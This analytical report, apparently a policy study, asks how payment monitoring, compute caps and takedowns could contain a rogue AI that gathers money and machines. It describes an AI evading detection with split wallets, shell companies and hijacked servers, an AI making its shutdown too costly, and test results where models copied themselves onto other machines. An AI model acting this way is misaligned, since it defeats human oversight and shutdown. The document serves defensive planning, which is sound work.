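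*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. These steps should make it easier to decide who responds, but they don't show that the responders could stop an AI in time. For international crises, Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting agreements for particular situations in advance, because improvising entirely would probably take too long. It accepts that governments may still lack the political will to use them.

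### A takeover over months or years

A slow takeover gives the weaker chokepoints time to work. Suppose an AI starts by spending $2,000 a day and doubles its spending every three months. It would pass $10,000 a day after about seven months and reach $512,000 a day after two years. Its income would have to grow too, leaving a long record of clients and suppliers for investigators to compare. A bank could file a first report and a follow-up well within the first year. If compute providers capped new customers at $10,000 a day, the AI would have to find more and more accounts, each with its own identity checks.

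Chip controls could also help over this period. A rule that takes a year to apply wouldn't stop the first copies, but it could limit the new hardware available when the AI tried to expand in the second year. Even cutting off the AI's income alone could work if it couldn't replace its rented machines within 25 days.

But all this assumes that someone will have grounds to act. The US reporting rule applies to transactions of at least $5,000 when a bank knows or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade certain rules. It also applies when such a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. If an AI earned its money openly, by selling good software through a properly registered company, its payments might not meet any of these conditions, and the company could grow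 in full view without giving anyone a reason to stop it.

The timing test measures how long the AI needs its suppliers, but over several years its suppliers and customers may also come to need the AI. One reader of *Superintelligence 6* imagined a stock-trading AI that arranged its investments so that shutting it down would be a financial disaster for many powerful firms. Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control would cover this case if regaining control were possible but extremely costly.

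The European exercises partly support this worry. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. FlowGPT was a product that criminals misused, not a rogue AI, but ministers would probably be just as reluctant to shut down a rogue AI that employed many people or ran an important service. The decision could therefore take longer as the AI grew, using up the extra time a slow takeover seemed to provide.

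The objection is strongest against controls that depend on someone suspecting a crime. Spending caps and chip licensing can instead apply to every customer above a certain size. A compute provider could also require each large customer to name a person who can shut down its systems, and check periodically that the person can do so. An AI that had persuaded someone to pose as its controller might still pass this check. Governments could also raise the caps for a company that had become popular or useful.

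Governments could deal with part of the problem by allowing intervention whenever an AI is outside human control, even if it has broken no other law. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and possibly mandatory reporting of incidents. Those rules would be easier to enforce in the first six months, when the AI in the example was spending less than $10,000 a day and few people would lose much if it stopped.

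## An AI that gathers resources in secret

A slow takeover gives defenders time only if they know it is happening, so if an AI gathers money and computing power in secret, payment monitoring is most useful for finding it. Authorities recover well under 1% of laundered funds, but one traceable payment might lead an investigator to the AI's machines.

### What each supplier can see

Each supplier sees a different part of what a customer is doing.

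| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | How many chips the customer uses, when, and how much data goes in and out | What the computing is for, or what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Bank or payment firm | Whom the customer pays, who pays the customer, sums and dates | What runs on the rented machines |
| Chip seller | What hardware it sold and to whom | Who has the hardware after a resale |
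| Electricity company | How much power a building draws | Which machines draw it, or who controls them |

Suppose an AI sets up six companies, each of which rents a few machines from a different provider. Each provider sees a small, ordinary customer. But if all six companies get their money from the same account, the bank that holds it can see a connection that the providers can't. The bank might still not find the pattern suspicious, because a human investor could also own six small software companies.

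Payment records don't help if the AI pays for nothing. They would have revealed little about ROME, for example, which mined cryptocurrency on its developers' own servers.

### How much payment monitoring adds

Payment monitoring improves detection only when it catches an AI that the compute provider has missed:

added detection = P(provider misses the AI) × P(payment monitoring catches it, given that the provider missed it)

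The percentages in these three illustrations are invented:

| Illustration | Provider catches | Payments catch, of those the provider missed | Added detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong provider | 90% | 30% | 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 points | 93% |
| Weak provider, separate evidence | 30% | 30% | 0.70 × 0.30 = 21 points | 51% |
| Weak provider, same false identity | 30% | 5% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5 points | 33.5% |

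With a strong provider, there is little left to catch. Even a perfect payment monitor could add only 10 points.

With a weak provider, the result depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes. In the last illustration, the provider and the bank rely on the same false identity, so an AI that gets past one usually gets past the other. The bank's monitor might be just as strong overall as the one in the row above. If it caught 88% of the AIs that the provider had found, it would catch about 30% of all the AIs, but the provider would already have found most of those.

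Making the two monitors independent therefore matters more than making either one stronger. If the bank caught 10% rather than 5% of the AIs that the provider missed, total detection would rise by another 3.5 percentage points. Replacing the shared identity check with separate evidence, such as where the customer's money comes from, would raise it by 17.5.

An AI that operates for years also has to avoid detection many times. If a monitor had a 5% chance of catching it each month, and each month were independent, the monitor would catch it within two years about 71% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁴). The real figure would be lower, because an identity that passed one month's check will probably pass the next.

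### North Korea's remote workers

The closest human case is North Korea's remote IT workers, who get programming jobs at foreign companies under false names and send most of their pay to their government. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 countries, estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Baker McKenzie quotes a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million.

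These estimates are hard to reconcile with the number of workers. The monitoring team counted 1,000 to 2,000 abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. If each earned $10,000 a month, the usual minimum quota, they would make about $170 million to $380 million a year. Either there are more workers than the team could confirm, or many earn far more than the quota. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea* (2024) reports a UN panel's range of $15,000 to $60,000 a month, so high earnings may explain much of the gap. Governments have investigated the scheme for years and still don't know its size to within a factor of two.

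The workers usually apply with a stolen or borrowed identity. If they get the job, the employer sends a laptop to an accomplice in the country where the worker claims to live. The accomplice keeps it running at home, often with dozens of others in a "laptop farm", and the worker logs in from abroad.

Many large companies missed them. Between 2020 and 2023, Christina Chapman, an accomplice in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The scheme made more than $17 million. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes another scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities to deceive more than 100 companies and made over $5 million.

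In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests, charges against 14 people and searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The two arrested men allegedly helped workers earn over $3 million between 2019 and 2026 from about 70 companies, some of them in cybersecurity (Greig, 2026). In all three cases, the average was only about $40,000 to $60,000 per employer, which would look like ordinary pay on a bank statement.

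The first warning often came from hiring staff or a laptop:

- KnowBe4, a cybersecurity company, interviewed a candidate four times by video, ran a background check and confirmed that he matched his photo, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024) reports that security software caught him when he began loading malware onto his new work computer.
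- The hiring team at Kraken, a crypto exchange, thought something was off about an applicant. They then found his email address on a list of suspected hackers, as Fortune (2025) reports.
- Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes an applicant whose CV repeated the job advertisement word for word and claimed experience with tools from before they existed. Nisos, an investigations company, sent him a specially prepared laptop. Its camera showed a closet full of other devices, and Nisos identified about 20 that were part of a laptop farm.

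Payment records probably contributed more than these cases show. Employers can publicise a strange interview, but US law forbids banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

The monitoring team says that Western payment platforms found and closed some of the workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked wages. It also describes a woman in Argentina who ran more than 20 accounts at Payoneer, a payment company, for just two workers. She had recruited other people, mostly Argentines, to lend their names. Payoneer says it has closed the accounts.

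The same false identity often gets a worker through both the employer's and the payment firm's checks. Brokers charge about $120 to $160 for packages that include verified accounts on freelance sites, LinkedIn, Payoneer and PayPal. If the site and the payment firm each check the same borrowed passport, the second check adds very little.

Comparing records can reveal deception that isn't visible in a single record. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, lists signs that freelance platforms should look for, including a payment account in someone else's name, frequent changes of bank details and several user accounts that share an identity document. A platform has the names of both the applicant and the account holder, so it can notice a mismatch that a bank would miss if it saw only its own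 customer's account.

### From stablecoin wages to the people holding them

Cryptocurrency can leave a better trail than bank transfers because its ledger is public. In June 2025, the US government asked a court to let it keep more than $7.74 million in digital assets that it had frozen and seized. The Justice Department's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered* alleges that North Korean workers earned the money at blockchain companies and elsewhere, and were often paid in the stablecoins USDC and USDT. It alleges that they then moved the money in small amounts, swapped it for other tokens and mixed it with other funds to hide where it came from.

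TRM Labs' *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $7.7 Million in Cryptocurrency* summarises how investigators traced the money. Employers paid into wallets that the workers controlled. The money then went to addresses that collected many workers' earnings, to exchange accounts under false names, and eventually to two senior North Koreans. Kim Sang Man ran an IT company under the defence ministry, and Sim Hyon Sop represented a North Korean state bank in Dubai.

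To find out who controlled the addresses, investigators used records from more than 84 exchange accounts. Many of the identity documents were false. The login records were more useful because they showed devices with Korean language settings connecting from Russia and the United Arab Emirates, and linked the same devices to several supposedly different people. This evidence didn't depend on genuine documents, so investigators could use it to expose accounts that had passed the exchanges' identity checks.

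But the investigation was slow. Sim's wallet received more than $24 million between August 2021 and March 2023, about three times the amount the government later tried to keep. TRM Labs sells cryptocurrency tracing, so it has an interest in reporting successes. And finding the two men didn't stop the laundering. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the Treasury has since accused two Russians of laundering about $3.5 million each for a North Korean company, much of it after Sim's indictment.

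### Where the comparison with an AI breaks down

North Korean workers have to pass as particular people, and most of the clues that exposed them came from that pretense. An AI could sell software through a website without an interview or a company laptop. Employers would then have fewer chances to notice it, and payment records might be one of the few sources of evidence left.

An AI could also hire helpers. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, or about 1% of what the scheme made, according to Fortune (2025). But paying helpers leaves a trail, and helpers can expose the operation. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, describes a chief executive whose employee vanished. A developer in India then demanded $10,000 in back pay for having done the employee's work.

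Investigators of North Korean workers also start with a legal advantage. Companies can't lawfully hire these workers, and many of the people and firms behind them are already on sanctions lists. A rogue AI wouldn't be on these lists, and its earnings may be lawful. It might also avoid careless habits such as reusing devices, although copies of one model could share habits that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

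Tracing money is more useful against a rogue AI than against the North Korean workers. The workers' money eventually goes to a government that won't cooperate, so tracing it may identify the people responsible without anyone being able to arrest them. A rogue AI has to spend much of its money on computing, so following its payments could lead to a provider that can switch off the AI's machines.

### Watching or freezing

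Once investigators find an account that may belong to a rogue AI, they have to decide whether to freeze it or keep watching. Freezing it cuts off the AI's access to that money but also alerts the AI. If they watch, they may find its other accounts and machines, but the AI can keep growing.

The North Korean workers show how people adapt to a block. After payment platforms closed their accounts, the workers increasingly turned to cryptocurrency. The monitoring team thinks they also began to keep many conversions below about $5,000 or $6,000 a day.

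Police have long faced the same choice with human suspects. Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) describes an agency asking a bank not to close an account, because the customer would probably move the money offshore, where nobody could monitor it. US law now requires the agency to send FinCEN a copy of any such "keep open" request (legal text published by PolicyRisk), and the bank must still report suspicious activity. The NCUA (2021), which regulates American credit unions, says the financial institution makes the final decision. A cautious bank could therefore close an AI's account and cause investigators to lose sight of it. The procedure also covers only financial institutions, so it wouldn't protect a compute provider that agreed to leave a suspected AI's machines running.

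Nisos's investigation shows that watching a covert group can reveal how it works, but also gives it time to continue. With law enforcement, Nisos observed the North Korean team behind its suspicious applicant for several months. It learned how the team's 22 operatives organised themselves, shared references and divided up jobs, and it warned at least one employer. But Rubrik says the team sent 160,000 job applications from June to September while Nisos watched. Over the longer period from December 2024 to September 2025, Nisos counted 76 job offers. Some companies may have hired a worker whom an earlier intervention would have stopped.

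Whether watching is worthwhile depends on whether investigators find the AI's resources faster than it adds new ones. If the only aim is to leave it with as few machines as possible, they should wait when:

growth during the wait × share still hidden afterwards < share hidden now

Suppose the AI has 100 machines and investigators know about 20. If they shut those down now, 80 remain. If the AI doubles in size every three months, it will have about 141 machines after six weeks. If investigators can find 60% of them by then, shutting those down will leave 56, so waiting is better. If they can find only 30%, 99 will remain, so acting now is better. Investigators need to find at least 44% of the machines for waiting to leave fewer running.

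This calculation leaves out any harm the AI does during those six weeks. It also works only if investigators can estimate how many machines they haven't found, which may be the hardest part.

Investigators should freeze an account early if the AI could soon cause serious harm, is about to stop depending on payments they can see, or is growing faster than they are learning about it. An early freeze also makes sense if the account holds most of the AI's money, because losing it would set the AI back even if it had other accounts.

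Watching makes sense if the AI is growing slowly, new payments keep leading to other accounts or machines, and someone can see enough of its activity to notice preparations for an attack. It is especially valuable if it may reveal something that many copies or accounts share. Oleksandr Didenko, for example, a Ukrainian who ran laptop farms and created fake accounts, supported at least 300 North Korean workers. His arrest in 2024, which the monitoring team said caused widespread disruption among them, did far more than closing one worker's bank account would have.

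Investigators can also limit the risk of waiting. A compute provider can hold the customer to the ordinary spending cap for new accounts, which slows the AI's growth without revealing that anyone suspects an AI. Banks, stablecoin issuers and providers can prepare to freeze every account and machine they know about at the same time, so that the first freeze doesn't give the AI time to save the rest. Before they start watching, investigators should agree on a deadline for freezing what they have found if nothing new turns up.

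## A few copies or many

Defenders could plausibly freeze the accounts and switch off the machines of four copies at once, but with four thousand they would almost certainly miss some. The number of copies a rogue AI can run depends first on the hardware each one needs.

### What one copy costs

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Air and colleagues ran an open model with 27 billion parameters on a single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and one with 122 billion on two H100s. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the A100 at $1.35 an hour in October 2026, or about $32 a day. Prices can be lower on marketplaces where owners rent out their own cards. In mid-November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* showed one A100 at 53 cents an hour and workstation cards with more memory than an A100 at typical prices of around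 $1.40.

H100 prices are less certain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an H100 price of $2.95 by November 28, and $9.52 for the newer B200. At these H100 prices, the 122-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $130 to $170 a day.

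The cost of running the largest models is less certain because their developers rarely disclose the hardware they use. The table uses 36 chips for Sastry and colleagues' estimate of "a few dozen". The last column shows how many copies could run under a spending cap of $10,000 a day, like the one suggested earlier for new cloud customers.

| Model | Chips per copy | Rent per day | Copies for $10,000 a day |
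|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | $32 | 308 |
| Open model, 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | $142 | 70 |
| Very large model (assumed) | 36 H100s | $2,549 | 3 |
| Very large model (assumed) | 36 B200s | $8,225 | 1 |

One set of chips can run several agents at once, so the AI might have more agents at work than these figures suggest. But all the agents sharing a machine would stop when someone switched it off.

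A very large model needs dozens of chips with fast connections between them, which in practice means a data centre. Its copies are few, expensive and easy to notice on a bill. A small model can run in far more places. Air and colleagues note that their two smallest successful models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, are within the size range that the research group Epoch AI considers suitable for consumer graphics cards. To find copies of models that small, a defender would have to search homes and offices as well as data centres.

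To use cheaper machines, a large AI would have to train a smaller model to imitate it or use a different model for some of its work. Either model might be less capable, and a different model might not share its goals. The capability gap between open and closed models does seem to be shrinking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. But those two models are much larger than the ones Air and colleagues ran on one or two chips, so the result is weak evidence about the cheapest copies.

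### When blocking income stops growth

A simple model shows how much of an AI's income defenders would have to block to stop its copies from multiplying. Each copy earns money, pays its own rent and spends whatever is left on new copies. The model uses six quantities:

- e is what one copy earns per day.
- b is the share of those earnings that defenders block.
- c is what one copy costs to run per day.
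- k is the cost of setting up a new copy.
- s is the number of new copies per existing copy per day on computing the AI doesn't pay for, such as hijacked servers.
- h is the daily removal rate.

After the block and the rent, a copy has e(1 − b) − c left. Dividing by k gives the number of new copies it can buy each day, so the population grows at a daily rate of:

growth = (e(1 − b) − c)/k + s − h

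Growth stops when the new copies only just replace the ones that defenders remove. Setting the growth rate to zero and solving for b gives the share of earnings to block:

b = 1 − (c + k(h − s))/e

The model assumes that every copy earns the same amount, that the AI reinvests everything, that new copies start work immediately and that there is always another machine to rent. It also counts only money that defenders stop, so an AI that gets around half of the blocks halves b.

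The figures below are illustrative. They all assume no unpaid computing (s = 0) and a running cost of $20 a day, which is between the cheapest A100 listing and Mills's price.

| Earnings per day (e) | Cost of a new copy (k) | Removed per day (h) | Share of earnings to block (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | 2% | 27% |
| $200 | $100 | 2% | 89% |
| $200 | $100 | 50% | 65% |
| $200 | $1,000 | 2% | 80% |
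| $200 | $1,000 | 10% | 40% |

A copy that earns $30 a day has little left after rent, so blocking about a quarter of its income is enough to stop it. A copy that earns $200 a day is much harder to stop. Even if defenders blocked 80% of its income, it would have $20 a day left after rent, and the population would grow by 18% a day. A capable programmer could plausibly earn $200 a day. North Korea's remote workers have a monthly quota of $10,000, or about $330 a day.

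Blocking 89% of an AI's income would be very hard. After the Binance theft, companies and authorities stopped about 45% of the money. That is only a rough guide, since it was a single theft rather than a stream of wages, but blocking 45% would be more than enough against the $30 copy and far too little against the $200 one.

Faster shutdowns make the payment block easier, but even if defenders raise the removal rate from 2% to 50% a day, they still have to block 65% of the income of a copy earning $200. Making new copies more expensive helps most when combined with removal, because the AI pays the set-up cost k again for every copy it replaces. Identity checks are one way to raise k. The false-identity packages that North Korean workers buy cost $120 to $160, more than the $100 set-up cost in the first three rows.

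The share of earnings that defenders must block also depends on running costs. If the AI needed two H100s per copy, at $142 a day per copy, and the other figures matched the table's second row, defenders would have to block only 28% of its earnings. A payment block therefore works best against copies whose income barely covers their rent, whatever their size. A very large copy that cost $2,549 a day but earned $25,000 would be harder to stop this way than a small one earning $30.

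### Copies that pay no rent

The formula needs a correction if some copies run on machines the AI doesn't pay for, because it charges every copy rent. If the copies pool their money, the share to block becomes:

b = 1 − (c + kh)(1 − s/h)/e

When s is zero, this gives the same answer as before. As s approaches h, the share that must be blocked rises toward 100%. For example, for the $200 copy with a removal rate of 2%, unpaid growth of 1% a day raises that share from 89% to 94.5%.

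If s is equal to or greater than h, no payment block is enough. Copies on hijacked machines can survive without income because there is no rent to pay, and they multiply at least as fast as defenders remove them. Defenders first have to bring h above s, by finding hijacked machines faster or making machines harder to break into. Even then, a complete block on income may work slowly. With h at 2% a day and s at 1% a day, the number of copies on hijacked machines would take about 69 days to fall by half.

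### The ceiling on copies

The growth model would eventually give more copies than there are computers, but the maximum is the number of suitable chips the AI can reach divided by the number each copy needs. If it can reach 10,000 chips, it can run at most 10,000 copies of a model that needs one chip, or 277 copies of a model that needs 36. The five survival dependencies that Gruetzemacher lists, from power to production, determine how many of those chips the AI can use and whether it can obtain more.

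Growth slows as the AI approaches this ceiling because free machines become scarce. One simple way to represent this is to multiply the rate of new copies by the share of machines still available. Call the ceiling M and the daily rate of new copies when machines are plentiful r. The population then settles at:

M × (1 − h/r)

For the $30 copy with no payment block, r is 10% a day, so removing 2% of copies a day would hold the population at 80% of the ceiling.

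Physical controls such as chip licensing reduce the number of copies that can eventually run, but they don't do much to slow early growth. The number of $30 copies would grow by 8% a day at first, doubling about every nine days. If nothing slowed them down, ten copies would fill 10,000 machines after about ten doublings, or three months. With half as many machines available, they would run out of room only nine days sooner. Defenders would also eventually have half as many copies to deal with, which could matter a great deal.

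The AI might run short of paying work before it ran short of machines. Ten thousand copies selling the same programming services would push down the price of those services, so e would fall as the population grew. The copies could also push up the rent on machines. The H200's rental price rose 14.7% in one week in November 2026 from ordinary market movements.

### One wallet or thousands

Two AIs with the same number of copies can be very different to contain, depending on whether the copies share their money.

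The simplest case is an AI with a few large copies, say four, each in a different data centre. Once investigators find them, four providers can shut them down. But the AI may have stored its weights elsewhere, which costs far less than running them. If it still has money, it can rent another 36 chips and start again. Freezing its money matters here mainly because it prevents this.

If many small copies share one wallet or exchange account, defenders can cut off all their funds without finding the machines they run on. If a stablecoin issuer freezes the shared wallet, for example, none of the copies can pay their next bill. A marketplace is also a single point of failure if all the copies rent from it, as agents built like the Automaton might.

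If each copy keeps its own money, each freeze affects only one copy. If a thousand copies earn equal amounts into a thousand wallets, blocking 89% of their income means freezing 890 wallets before the copies replace them. Finding and freezing five wallets a day would remove only 0.5% of the original copies daily. Freezing money then loses its main advantage, because it works much like shutting down machines one by one.

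Each copy can easily hold its own funds in cryptocurrency because, as Allen and colleagues note, people can create accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Identity checks make it harder to open many bank accounts. Allen and colleagues' survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but leaves open which threats are realistic.

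Splitting the money also has disadvantages for the AI. A copy with $100 in its own wallet and rent of $20 a day can survive only five days without work, while a thousand copies with a common fund can use it to pay rent for those without work. A new copy also needs starting money. If an older copy sends it $100 on a public ledger, the transfer links their wallets, and an investigator who finds one may be able to follow the payments to the rest. The copies can hide these links by mixing funds, at some cost and risk.

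Wallets that look independent may also depend on the same company. A thousand wallets might hold the same stablecoin, or cash out through the same exchange. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze all the wallets holding it once someone has identified them. Copies that behave alike might give themselves away, for instance by paying the same kind of bill at the same interval.

### How Emotet came back

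The closest precedent for removing thousands of copies comes from botnets, networks of computers that criminals infect and control remotely. One of the largest was Emotet, whose operators sold other criminals access to infected machines. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* attributes hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to Emotet.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled the Emotet malware, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They also sent the infected computers an update that would uninstall it. Investigators counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Only 45,000 were in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021), so American authorities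 acting alone could have reached less than 3% of them directly.

The operation worked because infected computers took their orders from servers that the authorities could seize. These servers were the equivalent of a shared wallet. Emotet had some protection against seizure. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the network company Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, reports that as many as 80% of the control servers the lab tracked in 2019 were themselves infected computers. But these computers relayed messages to a higher tier of servers, and the authorities took control of that tier too.

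Emotet was gone for almost ten months. It returned on November 14, 2021, with help from TrickBot, a separate botnet that had survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims after that takedown. So Emotet's operators could rebuild using machines that another group had already infected.

Black Lotus Labs found that the control servers came back in November, but the number of infected computers didn't start to rise noticeably until mid-January. By early March 2022, it had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries. That is 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, although the earlier count covered more than nine months and the later one less than four. The numbers fell sharply after March 4, to 2,855 infected computers and 36 control servers, but had risen to 6,435 and 62 when Black Lotus Labs published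 its report on March 8.

The same data allow a rough check on the removal rate. Emotet's main control servers stayed active for an average of 29 days after its return, compared with 38 in 2019. If the rate was steady, about 3% of them dropped out each day. Emotet's operators probably abandoned some of those themselves, so defenders removed a smaller share. This suggests that the rate defenders manage in ordinary times is closer to the illustrative 2% than to 50%.

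In the growth model, a takedown reduces the number of copies but leaves the growth rate unchanged. If copies double every nine days, removing 99% of them sets the AI back by about two months. Emotet took longer to return, but its human operators had to rebuild their servers and decide to resume. Copies that could spread without instructions might start again immediately. Defenders would need to keep removing survivors after the first operation, and use the delay to cut off the AI's income and fix the weaknesses it had exploited.

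A takedown can also target money. In the operation against another botnet, Qakbot, authorities deleted the malware from infected computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* puts the number of infected computers at more than 700,000. If each new copy cost $100, $8.6 million would pay for 86,000 replacements, so a rogue AI that kept its savings could undo much of a shutdown.

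Botnets are an imperfect guide to Gruetzemacher's swarm of replicating agents. Emotet could infect an ordinary office computer, but a copy of an AI needs a machine with a suitable chip. That should make the AI's copies fewer and slower to spread. But once a copy has its own weights, it doesn't need a control server, so seizing one wouldn't disable it.

### What tests of self-replication have found

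Evidence on whether current models could build such a swarm comes from tests of the separate skills involved and from experiments in which models attempt the whole process in a test network.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 tasks that resemble parts of the process, such as passing know-your-customer checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and machines, and worse at setting up copies on those machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed.

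The May 2026 break-in test by Air and colleagues covered the later steps together. The commercial models couldn't access their own weights, so they installed an open model on the target server. The table leaves out attempts that the models refused.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
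| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The open model with 27 billion parameters copied its own weights in 33% of its attempts, and the one with 122 billion did so in 19%, so the larger model wasn't better at this. The larger model also refused 62% of the time, and if those refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to 7%. Refusals are weak protection, though, because anyone who has an open model's weights can train the model to stop refusing.

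The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. With no further human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. Each copy could run independently of the one that made it. Longer chains weren't reliable. In a separate series with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy in the chain to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

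These tests were easier than the real world. Every target had a single, simple weakness and none of the usual defences. The researchers told the agents which server to attack and made sure it had the right chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both powerful enough and open to attack. However, the results are several months old. AISI has since tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra in other cyber evaluations, and the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took only nine months.

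Neither project shows that models want to copy themselves. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to do so as of its December 2025 report. The closest counterexample is *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which gave agents ordinary jobs on a realistic computer cluster, such as keeping a service running. Over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, according to Air and colleagues' summary. But they already had access to the cluster, and starting another copy can be a reasonable way to keep a service running, so this is quite different from an AI escaping to machines it has no permission to use.

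The success rates also can't be used directly as s in the growth model, because nobody has measured how often a copy would find a suitable target. It might not need to find many. If each copy found one every 16 days and a third of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would grow by about 2% a day before removals, enough to match a 2% removal rate without any income. At Opus 4.6's success rate, one target every 40 days would be enough. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

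## What payment monitoring costs legitimate AI agents

A bank that looks for rogue AIs among its customers has to check every AI agent that pays for things, and nearly all of those agents do lawful work for a person or a firm. The checks subject these customers to delays, refused payments and sometimes the loss of an account. The total burden depends first on how many lawful agents there are.

### How much agents buy

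So far, agents buy very little. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agent commerce "remains very small" compared with the rest of the business, and he expected the same for the next four quarters.

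Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (May 2026) cites an estimate by an outside firm, Presenc AI, that about 0.4% of online purchases, and 0.2% of their value, go through agents. The estimate is not based on Mastercard's own records. If it is right, the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Mastercard adds that a person still approves most of these payments, and that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase alone. OpenAI began letting people buy goods inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but scaled this back by March 2026 after merchants complained that few users went on to buy.

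Payments through x402, the standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, are easier to count because the ledger is public. But the counts vary widely depending on what analysts exclude.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's own total | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million |
| Visa and Artemis, without the test and sham payments they identified | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
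| Bitquery, every payment of the type x402 uses | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery, without one large bridge between blockchains | August 2026 | About 18 million | $317 million |
| Bitquery, agent payments outside two repetitive loops | August 2026 | 2.2 million | Not given |

The news site TFTC reported the Coinbase total, along with a count of about 69,000 active agents. The second row comes from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses figures from the data firm Artemis. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents, so it may have meant the typical payment. By comparison, in Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), McInerney said Visa's payments had passed $4 trillion in a quarter. At that rate, Visa handles $15 million about every 30 seconds.

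The last three rows come from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, found that 88% of the money went through the bridge, where people were moving their own funds. Two loops, on the blockchains Base and Polygon, accounted for 83% of the payments that looked like agents' purchases. In the Polygon loop, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others, for a total of about $57,000. Bitquery calls the remaining 2.2 million payments a month "the honest size of agent commerce today".

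Analysts disagree about how much of the traffic is fake. Forkast reports an Artemis estimate that about half of x402 transactions are artificial, mostly people trading with themselves. Four Pillars, a research firm that also cites Artemis, puts the share at 20% to 30%, down from around 90%. Estimates of real spending differ less. Forkast quotes $28,000 to $40,000 a day, and Visa's adjusted total averages a little over $40,000.

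A monitoring rule would therefore inconvenience few people today. That could change by 2030, since Mastercard cites forecasts that agents will be assisting with $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer spending a year by then.

### Why lawful agents look suspicious

Bitquery found a wallet on Base that made about three payments a second for 52 days, never pausing for more than a few minutes. It sent 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each to the same address, roughly $92,000 in total. If a person's card were used that often, day and night, a bank would assume it was stolen. Bitquery doesn't accuse the wallet's owner of breaking any law, and it doesn't know whether an AI controls the wallet, because a ledger doesn't record that.

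Banks also become suspicious when a customer keeps paying new recipients, which agents can hardly avoid. Nine in ten of the sellers that took these payments on Base in August were new that month, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers took another payment in August.

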